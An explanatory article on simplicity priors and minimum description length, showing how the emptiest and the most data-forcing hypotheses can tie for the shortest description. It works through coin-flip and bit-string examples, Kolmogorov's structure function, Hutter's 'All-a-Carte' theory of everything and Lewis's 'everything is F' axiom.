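# When the simplest explanation is a trivial one: degenerate solutions in simplicity-based learning

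## What is a simplicity prior, and what makes an explanation degenerate?

A simplicity prior assigns higher initial probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Statisticians use such priors to choose between models. Machine-learning researchers use them to explain why trained systems succeed on cases outside their training data, and philosophers of science see them as a precise form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits the facts. The preference for simplicity usually helps, but the shortest explanation of some data can be useless, such as a constant answer, a table of the observations, or the conclusion that a person wanted exactly what she did. These are degenerate explanations, and they occur in fields ranging from the theory of computation to the study of human motives.

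### Why fit alone cannot decide

Finite data always fit more than one hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends 10 dollars on apples at 1 dollar each and oranges at 2 dollars each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits one orange with eight apples, two oranges with six apples, and several other combinations.

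There is always another scientific law that fits the same data. Chaitin (2005), in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, traces this observation to Leibniz, who noted in 1686 that some equation passes through any finite set of points, however haphazard. In 1932 the mathematician Hermann Weyl argued that if laws may be arbitrarily complex, the idea of a law is empty, because some law always fits. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, describes the same problem in statistics. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass exactly through n data points. Because it also fits the random variation in the sample, it typically does very badly on a second sample from the same source, while a simpler curve that narrowly missed most of the first points does well.

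Collecting more of the same data does not remove the difficulty. Every new green emerald fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are green until some future date and blue afterwards" equally well. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the second kind of hypothesis famous in 1955.

### From a razor to a number

Epicurus advised keeping every theory that agrees with the observations, while William of Ockham's razor keeps only the simplest. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction reconciles the two by keeping every hypothesis that fits but giving the simpler ones more weight.

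Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at a measure of simplicity in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, meaning a machine that can run any program. Grünwald compares sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001, and a one-line loop prints it. Another records tosses of a fair coin, and its shortest program is almost certainly a print command containing the whole sequence. Changing the computer changes K by at most a constant that does not grow with the data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, warns that this constant matters when the question concerns one particular sequence. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) notes that a contrived vocabulary can make Goodman's colour-changing hypothesis the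 shorter one. No program can compute K for every input, so practical methods use narrower description languages in which they can find the shortest description.

Solomonoff's prior turns length into probability. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, explains it as the behaviour of a universal computer that reads fair coin flips where its program should be. A particular program p, with a length of |p| bits, comes up with probability 2^(−|p|). Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits shorter than its rival starts with 1,024 times as much. The prior probability of a string x adds up the weights of all programs whose output begins with x:

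$$P(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here U is the universal computer. The probability that the symbol a comes next is then P(xa) / P(x).

This predictor averages over all the programs that still fit instead of choosing one. People who want an explanation usually do choose one, and the best explanation need not give the best forecast. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of a coin whose chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, with evidence that favours 1/3 by two to one. The best single hypothesis is that the chance of heads is 1/3, but the best prediction for the next toss is the weighted average, 4/9. Degenerate explanations do most of their damage when someone commits to a single hypothesis, because a useless one then replaces all the others.

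### Two-part codes and a lopsided coin

The standard way to commit is the minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen developed in a series of papers from 1978 onwards. A two-part code for data D first states a hypothesis H and then states the data with the help of that hypothesis. MDL selects the hypothesis that makes the total length smallest:

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

A suitable code can describe an outcome of probability P in −log₂ P bits, give or take rounding, so likely outcomes get short codewords and unlikely ones get long codewords. By Bayes's rule, the most probable hypothesis given the data is the one that minimises −log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D|H). If the prior P(H) is 2^(−L(H)), that expression is the two-part sum, so choosing the shortest code is the same as choosing the most probable hypothesis under a simplicity prior.

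Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 flips, with the 100 tails scattered in no particular order. If the hypothesis is that the coin is fair, every sequence of 1,000 flips has the same probability, 2^(−1000), so the second part of the code needs 1,000 bits. Stating the hypothesis takes very few bits. If the hypothesis is instead a literal list of the flips, stating it takes about 1,000 bits, one for each flip, and the second part needs none.

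A biased-coin model does better than either. Vitányi and Li describe encoding a sequence by stating the number of heads, then which of the sequences with that many heads occurred. The number of heads can be anything from 0 to 1,000, so stating it takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,001). About 6.4 × 10^139 sequences of 1,000 flips contain exactly 900 heads, a tiny fraction of all 2^1000 sequences, and an index into them takes about 464 bits.

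| Hypothesis | Bits to state it | Bits to state the flips, given it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | a few | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| A literal list of the flips | about 1,000 | 0 | about 1,000 |
| A biased coin, 900 heads | 10 | 464 | 474 |

The total is about the same if the model uses a probability of heads, 0.9, instead of a count. Each head then takes about 0.15 bits to encode and each tail about 3.3, so the flips take 469 bits, plus the few bits needed to write down 0.9.

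So ordinary MDL rejects both useless extremes by more than 500 bits, but only if the code is chosen before the data arrive. Anyone who has already seen the flips can invent a code in which the single digit 1 stands for that exact sequence. Grünwald shows that with a code chosen in advance, the fraction of sequences that shrink by more than k bits is below 2^(−k). A fair coin therefore has less than one chance in a million of producing a sequence that shrinks by more than 20 bits, so luck is not a plausible explanation for a saving of 526 bits. Rejecting both extremes also depends on the second part recording the flips in a plain way. In ideal MDL, where any program may compress either part, the two extremes can tie for the shortest description.

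The same scarcity of short descriptions explains why brevity helps with prediction. At most 2^k rules have a description of k bits or fewer, so a bad rule that short is unlikely to fit a large sample by accident. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the standard guarantee. Suppose n examples come independently from one source and the true rule has a description of k bits. Then, with confidence 1 − δ, the shortest rule that fits the examples is wrong on at most a fraction (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n of further cases from that source. For a 100-bit rule, 10,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, the limit is about 0.74 per cent.

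Preferring simple explanations doesn't require the world to be simple. Grünwald regards MDL as a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. If the data follow an exponential curve, which no polynomial matches exactly, MDL picks polynomials of higher and higher degree as the sample grows, and with high probability they converge on the curve. Philosophers still dispute how much of this success is due to simplicity. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses John Norton's claim that appeals to simplicity only stand in for specific background facts about a domain, but argues that the preference for simplicity can still have a methodological justification. Sterkenburg is more sceptical. He points out that every computable predictor favours short descriptions in some language, so the advice to prefer simplicity is empty until someone specifies the language.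 In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith warns against a usage he calls "trivial simplicity", in which "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand" and Occam's razor becomes true by definition.

### What makes an explanation degenerate

A degenerate explanation is a hypothesis that scores well on fit and brevity but does not answer the question that prompted the inference. The definition refers to a question because the same hypothesis can be useful for one purpose but not another. For example, the 474-bit account of the coin is useful for predicting the next flip, but not for predicting whether heads would still come up nine times in ten if a different person threw the coin.

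Some degenerate explanations fail to predict new cases. Chaitin's example is a theory exactly as long as the facts, which outputs them "as is" and explains nothing. A literal list of 1,000 flips likewise can't be used to predict flip 1,001. Other rules may predict well on familiar cases but fail on unfamiliar ones. Yang and colleagues study language models that read the whole written record of a computation, including intermediate results. If one of those results equals the final answer throughout training, "copy that value" can be a shorter rule than the real procedure. It fits every training example, and the guarantee above fully applies to it, but only for cases from the same source. In their experiments, the performance of models that read the whole record collapsed on computations only modestly longer than those in training.

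A short, accurate formula may not answer "what if?" questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a correlation between violent video games and aggression in the playground. The games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or neglect at home may cause both. A one-line formula for the correlation could accurately predict which children will fight, but a school could not use it to work out what banning the games would achieve.

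Degenerate explanations can also arise when we try to infer what someone wants. If a player loses at chess, an observer can say that she wanted to make exactly the moves she made. This explanation is short and fits every move, but it doesn't identify her goal, because she could have been trying to win and blundered, or she could have been letting a child beat her. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) states the general problem in its title.

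Three forms of degenerate explanation recur across these fields. An empty hypothesis contains nothing about the data, so the second part of the code has to describe all of it. For the lopsided coin, "the coin is fair" comes close to this, since all 1,000 flips still have to be spelled out. A data-forcing hypothesis, like the literal list, contains the data outright and leaves the second part empty. In the third form, the hypothesis is a pair, and the data constrain only the combination. Accounts of behaviour often pair a reward function, which scores states or actions and represents what an agent wants, with a planner, which turns the reward function into a rule for acting and so contains all of the agent's rationality and bias. The behaviour alone does not determine how to divide the explanation between them. It fits a planner with every action already written into it and a reward function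 that is zero everywhere. It also fits a reward function that rewards exactly the observed actions and a planner that simply collects the most reward. In both cases, one member of the pair accounts for all the behaviour and the other is uninformative, just as ten apples and no oranges could account for the whole shopping bill.

A trivial answer is sometimes the right one. Suppose the coin had landed heads 503 times. The biased-coin model would then need 10 bits for the count and about 995 for the index, or 1,005 in all, a few more than the fair-coin hypothesis. The fair-coin hypothesis would be the right choice, because there is no bias worth reporting and the order of the flips has no pattern. Vitányi and Li make the same point about ideal MDL, which correctly selects the trivial hypothesis when the data are random. They call such data typical for that hypothesis, meaning that the data have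 no regularity beyond what it already describes. The sequence with 900 heads does have a further regularity, its surplus of heads, so choosing the fair-coin hypothesis for that sequence would be a mistake.

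## Why do the emptiest and the fullest hypotheses tie for the shortest description?

Ordinary MDL could reject both useless accounts of the lopsided coin because the second part of its code recorded the flips in a plain way. Ideal MDL drops that restriction and lets any program compress either part. Stating the hypothesis H then takes K(H) bits, and stating the data D with its help takes K(D|H) bits, the length of the shortest program that outputs D when given H as input. Vitányi and Li show that the empty hypothesis and the data-forcing hypothesis then have the same total, and that no other hypothesis has a total shorter by more than a constant.

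### How the tie arises

An empty hypothesis, such as "the data are some string of symbols", can be described by the same short program whatever the data are, so K(H) is close to 0. It doesn't help produce the data, so K(D|H) is close to K(D), and the total is about K(D).

The data-forcing hypothesis is "the data are exactly D". Stating it requires specifying D, which takes about K(D) bits. The second part of the description is then empty, so the total is again about K(D).

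Now take any hypothesis at all. Put the shortest program for H in front of the shortest program that turns H into D, and add a short routine that runs them in order. The result is a program that outputs D, and by definition no such program is shorter than K(D). Therefore

$$K(H) + K(D \mid H) \ge K(D) - c$$

where c, the length of the joining routine, is the same for all data and all hypotheses. Both extremes reach this floor. Which of them comes out a few bits shorter depends on the programming language. Vitányi and Li's definition of ideal MDL includes a tie-break in favour of the smallest K(H), but that only makes things worse here, because the hypothesis with the smallest K(H) is the empty one.

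Good hypotheses reach the floor too, and so do many arbitrary ones. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, rely on an identity called the symmetry of information: describing two objects takes the same number of bits in either order. Applied to a hypothesis and its data, it gives

$$K(H) + K(D \mid H) \approx K(D) + K(H \mid D)$$

apart from terms that grow only with the logarithm of the lengths involved. The last term, K(H|D), is the information in the hypothesis that nobody could work out from the data. Ideal MDL therefore penalises a hypothesis only for containing material unrelated to the data. The number of heads in a sequence, its first half and every third flip are all easy to compute from the sequence, so hypotheses that state any of these do equally well. The total length cannot separate a real regularity from an arbitrary extract.

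### What the plain code contributes

Ordinary MDL avoids the tie by fixing the length of the second part at −log₂ P(D|H), which Grünwald considers the only reasonable choice when hypotheses assign probabilities to data. Vitányi and Li compare this code with an unrestricted program on a run of n heads, under the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The fixed-length rule gives n bits for any sequence of n flips, including the run of heads. The unrestricted program only has to contain the number n and an instruction to print that many heads, so it needs at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, plus a constant. For a million heads, the first takes 1,000,000 bits and the second at most about 29, plus the constant.

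The short program exploits a regularity that the fair-coin hypothesis does not describe. It does not use the assumption that the coin is fair, yet ideal MDL still counts the program's shortness in favour of that hypothesis.

Vitányi and Li turn this into a case where Bayes's rule and ideal MDL disagree. They compare two hypotheses about the probability p of a 1, p = 1/2 and p ≠ 1/2, each with a prior probability of one half. The data are n zeros, where n has no short description. Encoding the data takes n bits under p = 1/2 and, by their estimate, about zero bits under p ≠ 1/2, so Bayes's rule selects p ≠ 1/2. The hypothesis p ≠ 1/2 does not fix a single probability for the data, and their estimate corresponds to the best case, p = 0. Bayes's rule still selects p ≠ 1/2 if we average evenly over all values of p, because the data then have probability 1/(n + 1) and take only about log₂ n bits.

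Ideal MDL does not favor either hypothesis, because both take only a few bits to state and, with either one, a program of roughly log₂ n bits can produce the n zeros. Vereshchagin and Vitányi make the hypotheses precise by comparing p = 1/2 with p = 0. They find the same tie, although the zeros have a probability of 2^(−n) under p = 1/2 and are certain under p = 0.

### Typical data

The repair is easiest to follow when each hypothesis is a finite set of strings, S, and amounts to the claim that the data string x is one of its members. The plain code for x is then its position in a list of the set, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. If x has no special feature within the set, no program can do much better than that. If it does have one, a program can exploit it. The difference is the randomness deficiency:

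$$\delta(x \mid S) = \log_2 |S| - K(x \mid S)$$

Data are typical of S when this difference is close to zero. There are few short programs, so most members of any set are typical of it. At most about one in 2^c can have a difference above c bits. Gao, Li and Vitányi, in *Applying MDL to Learning Best Model Granularity*, give a run of a hundred heads as an example of data that are not typical of a fair coin. Vereshchagin and Vitányi illustrate typicality with a photograph of rain. If a sender doesn't have the capacity to transmit the whole picture, they can send just the fact that it shows rain and let the receiver place the drops at random. The new picture will serve as well as the original.

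Ideal MDL does not account for differences in typicality, even when neither hypothesis is absurd. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe a string of n bits whose complexity is about n/2. It belongs to the set of all n-bit strings and also to a much smaller set with about 2^(3n/4) members, and both sets have very short descriptions. With either set as the hypothesis, a program of about n/2 bits can produce the string, so ideal MDL scores the two sets about equally. But the string's deficiency is n/2 in the large set and only n/4 in the small one, which means the small set captures much more of what is special about the string.

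Requiring typical data eliminates the empty hypothesis whenever the data contain a pattern. It doesn't eliminate the data-forcing hypothesis, since every string is perfectly typical of the set that contains only itself. Andrey Kolmogorov's 1974 proposal deals with both. Among the sets that contain x and whose total, K(S) + log₂|S|, is within a constant of K(x), it selects the one with the smallest K(S), called the minimal sufficient statistic. Each pattern that an empty hypothesis misses now adds to its total all the bits that the pattern could have saved, and the data-forcing hypothesis is rejected whenever a simpler set reaches the same total.

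Vitányi and Li also state a theorem that ideal MDL, applied to finite sets, selects the minimal sufficient statistic. This can hold only if the second part of the description is log₂|S| bits long, but their definition of ideal MDL makes it K(D|H) bits long. Under that definition, the set of all n-bit strings always gives the shortest total description and is always among the simplest sets that do, which is the tie they describe a few pages later.

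### A string with a known number of ones

Suppose a string of 1,000,000 bits contains 247,613 ones in no particular order. Assume that its length is known in advance, that the number 247,613 has no special description, and that small fixed overheads can be ignored. Stating the number of ones takes about 20 bits. Roughly 2^807,463 strings have that many ones, so specifying which of them this is takes 807,463 bits. Since the string has no other regularity, no program much shorter than the total of 807,483 bits can produce it.

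| Set of strings | Bits to specify the set | Bits for the position in it | Plain total | Total with free compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000,000 bits | a few | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 807,483 |
| Strings with 247,613 ones | 20 | 807,463 | 807,483 | 807,483 |
| One of 1,024 equal slices of that set | 30 | 807,453 | 807,483 | 807,483 |
| The string alone | 807,483 | 0 | 807,483 | 807,483 |

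With free compression, all four hypotheses tie. The plain total rules out the set of all strings, and preferring the smallest K(S) among the rest leaves the set of strings with 247,613 ones. The slice takes 10 more bits to specify but saves 10 bits on the position, so those 10 bits describe a chance feature of this string. The minimal sufficient statistic contains 20 bits of structure and leaves the other 807,463 bits as noise.

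If the million bits had no regularity, their complexity would be about 1,000,000. The set of all strings would then give the shortest possible description, so the method would correctly return the trivial model.

Kolmogorov drew the whole trade-off as a curve, the structure function. For each allowance of α bits, it gives the logarithm of the size of the smallest set that contains x and has a description within that allowance:

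$$h_x(\alpha) = \min \{ \log_2 |S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le \alpha \}$$

The curve can never fall noticeably below the line K(x) − α, because the two parts together must be enough to produce x. For the string in the table, the curve starts at 1,000,000, reaches the line at an allowance of about 20 bits, and then follows it down, losing one bit of set size for each extra bit of description. The models underfit to the left of the point where the curve meets the line, and to the right they absorb more and more noise until the set contains only the string itself.

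Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that the height of the curve above the line equals, apart from logarithmic terms, the smallest randomness deficiency that any set within that allowance can achieve. So the set that gives the shortest plain two-part code is also close to the best-fitting one. This result holds for every individual string, whereas statistical guarantees usually hold only with high probability. But the logarithmic terms for a million-bit string can amount to 20 bits or more, which makes the result too coarse to certify a model as small as the one in the table. That example relies on the direct count instead.

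### The Fundamental Inequality

The same question arises for hypotheses that assign probabilities. Bayes's rule minimises −log₂ P(D|H) − log₂ P(H), while ideal MDL minimises K(D|H) + K(H). Vitányi and Li's Fundamental Inequality states when one sum can stand in for the other. It has two conditions: the data must be typical of the probabilities that H assigns, and H must be typical of the prior P. If both hold, then

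$$K(D \mid H) + K(H) - \alpha \;\le\; -\log_2 P(D \mid H) - \log_2 P(H) \;\le\; K(D \mid H) + K(H)$$

Here α is the number of bits needed to describe both the probability distribution that H assigns to data and the prior over hypotheses. The upper limit holds because no program can compress a typical outcome below its plain code length. The lower limit holds because a program can always describe the distribution and then use the plain code, which adds at most α bits.

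A hypothesis can fail to be typical of the prior. Suppose 2^n hypotheses are labelled with n-bit strings and have equal prior probability. The hypothesis labelled with n zeros then has a code length of n bits under the prior, but a program of about log₂ n bits can output its label. With a prior of 2^(−K(H)), the two lengths agree for every hypothesis, so every hypothesis is typical of the prior and only the typicality of the data remains to be checked. In the example where the data are n zeros, they are far from typical of p = 1/2, and the inequality fails.

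When ideal MDL and Bayes's rule both select from hypotheses that satisfy the conditions, the hypothesis MDL selects is at least 2^(−α) times as probable, given the data, as the one Bayes's rule selects. This guarantee is strong for simple distributions but weakens for complicated hypotheses, where α can be as large as K(H). The inequality also does not rule out the data-forcing hypothesis, because the data are typical of it. Ruling it out still requires the separate preference for the smallest K(H).

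Gao and colleagues point out that typical outcomes make up almost all of the probability under any hypothesis, so ideal and ordinary MDL will usually agree if one of the candidates generated the data. They tested ordinary MDL on two small practical problems: how densely to sample the pen strokes of handwritten characters, and how many hidden units a neural network needs to model a robot arm. In both cases, the setting with the shortest code also worked best on new examples. Compression takes no account of what a model means, so they chose problems where meaning doesn't matter, such as setting a sampling interval.

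Because the method requires data to be typical of the hypothesis, it will reject the true hypothesis if a fair coin happens to land tails 100,000 times in a row. Vereshchagin and Vitányi accept this, and argue that a method that chose the fair coin from such data would be a bad one, even though its answer would be correct. More generally, Vitányi and Li warn that data that fit a complex true hypothesis too perfectly can lead ideal MDL to choose a false simple one and treat the differences as measurement errors.

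### What can be checked

No algorithm can find the minimal sufficient statistic for every string, even when given K(x). We could run all programs up to a certain length in parallel and keep the shortest two-part code found so far. The best candidate would eventually stop changing, but we would have no way to tell that it had.

Typicality is even harder to measure directly. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that no procedure can steadily approach the smallest achievable deficiency, either from above or from below. In *Algorithmic statistics*, Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) illustrate the practical consequence with scientists who propose competing models. None of them can prove that her model leaves no feature of the data unexplained. But each can count the bits in her program and the members of her set, so they can compare total lengths. The theorem about the structure function justifies using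 that comparison instead of comparing typicality directly.

The repair also requires that a program specifying a set list all the members and then stop. Vereshchagin and Shen show what happens if the program may keep adding members forever, with no sign that the list is complete. Let x have complexity k, and take the set of all strings with complexity at most k. A program can discover these strings one after another given only the number k, so specifying the set would take about log₂ k bits. The set has about 2^k members, so specifying the position of x would take about k bits. The problem of the empty hypothesis would then return, because every string would have a tiny model that fits it and comes close to the minimum total.

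A related measure called sophistication needs the same protection. Koppel proposed it to measure the meaningful part of an object's complexity, so that a random string, which is complex but has no structure, would score low. It divides a description of a string x into a program and an input for that program. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest program whose combined length with its input is within c bits of the length of the shortest description of x. Koppel required the program to halt on every input of the relevant length. Without that requirement, the program could be a general-purpose interpreter with the shortest program for x as its input, and every string would have the same low sophistication.

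### Strings that no simple model fits

A counting argument shows that some strings have no good simple model. Consider all sets of million-bit strings that have at most 2^800,000 members and can be described in at most 100,000 bits. There are fewer than 2^100,001 such sets, so together they contain fewer than 2^900,001 strings and leave out most of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings. Let x be the first string, in alphabetical order, that they leave out.

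For this string, K(x) is only a little over 100,000 bits. Among the programs of up to 100,000 bits that eventually halt, one runs longest. Anyone who has that program can run it to the end, run all the others for the same time, collect the sets they have listed and find x. But any set that contains x and has a description of at most 100,000 bits must have more than 2^800,000 members. Specifying the position of x in such a set takes more than 800,000 bits, while a program of little more than 100,000 bits can produce x, so the deficiency is at least about 700,000 bits. With an allowance only slightly above 100,000 bits, the data-forcing hypothesis becomes available and fits perfectly, but it only copies the data, so there is no useful hypothesis between it and the ones that fit badly.

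Theorists call strings without a good simple model non-stochastic. Kolmogorov distinguished strings that are random only in the negative sense of having no short description from those that are positively random, meaning typical of something simple. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that the structure function can take essentially any shape that stays at or above the floor and never falls too slowly. Vereshchagin and Shen call the strings at one extreme antistochastic. Apart from slices of the same sets, such a string has only two explanations, the empty hypothesis (the set of all strings of its length) and the data-forcing one (the string itself).

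Such data are probably rare in practice. Leonid Levin, who worked out the possible shapes of the curve for Kolmogorov, never published the result because he did not believe that such strings could exist in the world. They contain a great deal of information about which programs halt, and no ordinary process supplies that. In support, Vereshchagin and Shen show that a randomised algorithm has at most about a 2^(−α) chance of outputting a string for which every model of α bits or fewer has a deficiency above α, apart from factors that grow slowly with the length of the string.

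Vereshchagin and Vitányi nevertheless think the situation could be common when a complex process generates a small sample. This is compatible with the bound, which has a hidden factor that doubles with each bit in the description of the algorithm and so excludes little when the source takes more than α bits to describe. Although a simple source almost never produces data without a simple model, a complex one can, and with a short sample from it, there may be no model that saves more bits than it takes to describe.

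### Where structure ends and noise begins

Even for ordinary strings, the boundary between structure and noise depends on a chosen tolerance, because the minimal sufficient statistic is the simplest set whose total is close enough to K(x). Almost any shape of curve can occur, so some strings have a curve that runs slightly above the line for a long way before touching it. For these strings, a small increase in the tolerance moves the boundary from the far end of that stretch to the near end, and thousands of bits change from structure into noise. Sophistication has the same weakness because it depends on a margin of c bits.

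Rewriting the data can also move the boundary. Replacing x with its own shortest program leaves a string with no regularity, so the new string is typical of the set of all strings of its length, and the structure of x appears to vanish. Ordinary changes of format don't have this effect. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that any computable recoding that pairs all strings one to one shifts the curve by no more than the length of the recoding's description.

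They also found that at a critical level of complexity, where the shortest total drops, all the best models of a string contain the same information, up to logarithmic terms. At other levels, the best models can contain different information. For a string with no pattern, "it begins with these 500 bits" and "it ends with these 500 bits" can be equally good models with nothing in common.

However, the shared information at a critical level is equivalent to the number of strings whose complexity is at most α, which depends on α and the choice of computer but not on x. Two unrelated strings with a critical level at the same α would therefore have best models with the same content. This doesn't affect the string with 247,613 ones, whose model is so small that it is lost in the logarithmic terms. But it means that a large minimal sufficient statistic may not resemble anything a scientist would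 call the structure of the data. Vereshchagin and Shen acknowledge that such models are far from practice, and describe work that admits only sets from a chosen family, such as sets that each contain all strings differing from a central string in at most a given number of places. Restricting ordinary MDL to polynomials or biased coins involves the same tradeoff, because it will miss some regularities but lets people decide beforehand what kind to look for.

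## How can a very short theory cover everything and predict nothing?

In each code compared so far, the hypothesis and the second part together were enough to reproduce the data. A theory can look far shorter if its length leaves out some of the information needed to reproduce the data, such as the observer's position in the world, the definition of a word, or the design of the computer that runs the program.

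### A universe that contains every history

Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives an extreme example. Write the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, one after another, as a single endless string:

$$110111001011101111000\ldots$$

A program of a few lines can print all the binary numbers in order as one endless string. This string contains every finite sequence of bits, because putting a 1 in front of any sequence makes it a binary number. If the whole history of our universe could be recorded as a finite string u, the program's output would contain u too, and the program would be a perfect theory of everything. Hutter calls this the "All-a-Carte" universe and says it is really a theory of nothing.

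The theory is useless for prediction because the string also contains every other history. Each sequence of a given length occurs equally often in the string, so a record of everything up to today is followed by a 0 exactly as often as by a 1. Someone who knew only the past and the theory would have to give even odds on every future observation.

If we knew our position in the string, we could read off what comes next. But describing that position takes as many bits as the shortest description of our world, u, apart from a fixed overhead and the few bits needed to state its length n. This is because "go to this position and copy out the next n digits" would be a program for u, and no program for u is shorter than K(u). If u were a million bits with no pattern, its address would take about a million bits.

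### Charging for the observer's location

Hutter's remedy is to count the address. Let q be a program that prints a universe, and let s be a program that reads this output and extracts what one observer has recorded so far, such as the data from a video camera. Among the pairs that reproduce the record exactly, the rule selects the one with the smallest value of

$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s)$$

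The observer then runs the same pair further to forecast what the camera will record next.

In an ordinary large universe, the address is short. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed. If we number them by date of formation, 75 bits identify the Sun. Another 3 bits identify the Earth among eight planets, and 33 more identify one person among seven billion, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a program for gravity and the standard model of particle physics, which covers all the other known forces, would fill about ten pages, or 160,000 bits, and might shrink to a tenth of that. The address would add less than 1 per cent even to the shorter program.

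| Model | Length of the theory | What the observer still has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| All-a-Carte universe | a few lines | the entire history of our universe |
| Every computable universe | a short program | a complete theory of our universe, then a place in it |
| String theory | elegant laws with almost no free constants | how the extra dimensions fold up, then a place |
| Standard model plus gravity | about ten pages, including some 20 measured constants | a place, about 111 bits |

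Hutter expects string theory and the standard model to need about the same total amount of information, because the choice of how to fold string theory's extra dimensions replaces the standard model's measured constants. He makes a similar point about Lee Smolin's proposal that black holes produce new universes with different properties. The proposal accounts for the existence of a universe like ours, but it predicts little until someone specifies which universe is ours.

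The rule also covers the move from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred astronomy. A geocentric model describes the sky more or less as people on Earth see it, so its locating program is simple. A heliocentric model needs extra code to convert orbits around the Sun into positions seen from a moving planet. If both fit the observations perfectly, the heliocentric model wins only when its laws are shorter by more than the conversion costs:

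$$\text{Length}(q_G) - \text{Length}(q_H) > \text{Length}(s_H) - \text{Length}(s_G)$$

For imperfect models, Hutter adds the length of a table that corrects every wrong digit. Copernicus's model was simpler than Ptolemy's but at first no more accurate, so its advantage had to come from the inequality. After Kepler refined Copernicus's model, the geocentric model also needed the longer table of corrections. Hutter does not count the bits for either model, so this explains what the comparison depends on but does not measure the difference.

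A multiverse that runs every possible program is the borderline case. To locate ourselves in it, we would have to specify the program q that generates our universe. The multiverse theory plus q is only a fixed number of bits longer than q alone. This makes it almost as good as whatever theory physicists eventually find, but only because it has to include that theory, which they would still have to find.

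The rule has a gap because the formula doesn't require the locating program to locate anything. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, notes that the program may perform any computation, not only copy out a stretch of the universe. It could therefore ignore the universe it was given, compute ours from the laws of physics and extract the observations from that. Paired with such a program, the All-a-Carte universe gives a theory only a fixed number of bits longer than the best pair, and so does a universe made entirely of zeros. Hutter's conclusion that the All-a-Carte universe becomes the longest complete theory holds only if the locating program spells out our history digit by digit.

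This is the same tie between empty and data-forcing hypotheses, but it does less harm here because the forecasts come from running the two programs together, and one of them must contain the laws of physics. The rule doesn't settle how much of the description belongs to the world and how much to the observer. Hutter tentatively suggests that a non-trivial q in the best pair would be evidence for an objective reality. That evidence would be weak, because the margin is a fixed number of bits that depends on the programming language.

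Hutter also assumes that a program could generate the world, that the observer is a computable process inside it, and that the observer's experience is a single growing string of bits. As an illustration, he suggests that this string could be the signals in the sensory nerves. Leuenberger questions this because damage to the visual cortex changes what a person experiences even when the eyes send the same signals. He uses the states of the whole brain instead.

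Hutter justifies choosing the shortest pair by assuming that we are equally likely to live in the universe generated by any program up to some very large length L. Adding useless bits to the end of a program doesn't change its output, so a universe whose shortest program has l bits is generated by about 2^(L−l) of these programs. Universes with shorter programs are therefore more likely, with the same weighting as in Solomonoff's prior. The argument takes the computer as given, and on a different computer, the short programs would generate different universes.

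### The axiom "everything is F"

Philosophers had met a similar problem decades earlier, when debating what makes something a law of nature. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, David Lewis (1983) defended the view that laws are the regularities that follow from the best summary of the facts. True systems of axioms range from long and very informative to short and uninformative, and the best summary is the one that best balances simplicity and information. If every coin in someone's pocket happens to be silver, that regularity is true but isn't a law, because an axiom for it would add too little information to justify the added complexity.

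Lewis then showed how to make any system maximally simple. For a system S of any length, we can introduce a word F that applies to all the things in worlds where S holds and to nothing else. The single axiom "everything is F" is true in exactly the worlds where S is true, so it implies everything that S implies. Adding more truths to S doesn't make this axiom any more complex, so the best system may as well include every truth. Every regularity then counts as a law of nature, including the one about the coins in the pocket.

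Defining F would take as long as stating S, but the definition isn't among the axioms, so its length isn't counted. The same thing happened in the coin example, when someone who had already seen the flips let the digit 1 stand for the whole sequence.

Lewis's answer was to let the basic words in the axioms refer only to perfectly natural properties, which are the ones that make things objectively similar, as mass and charge do. F is not one of these, because the things that are F have nothing in common except that they exist in worlds where S is true. "Everything is F" therefore has to be translated into natural vocabulary, and the translation is as long as S. Lewis also considered counting only what can be deduced from the axioms in a formal calculus, but he thought this was unnecessary once the vocabulary was restricted and unlikely to work by itself.

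This raises the question of how anyone could know which properties are natural before knowing the laws. Lewis replied that scientists discover both at once, as a "package deal". Physicists proposed the quark colours, for example, because they could not find a satisfactory system of laws without them. Lewis admitted that it was still hard to say what makes one formulation simpler than another, but argued that the problem could not be solved at all without restricting the vocabulary.

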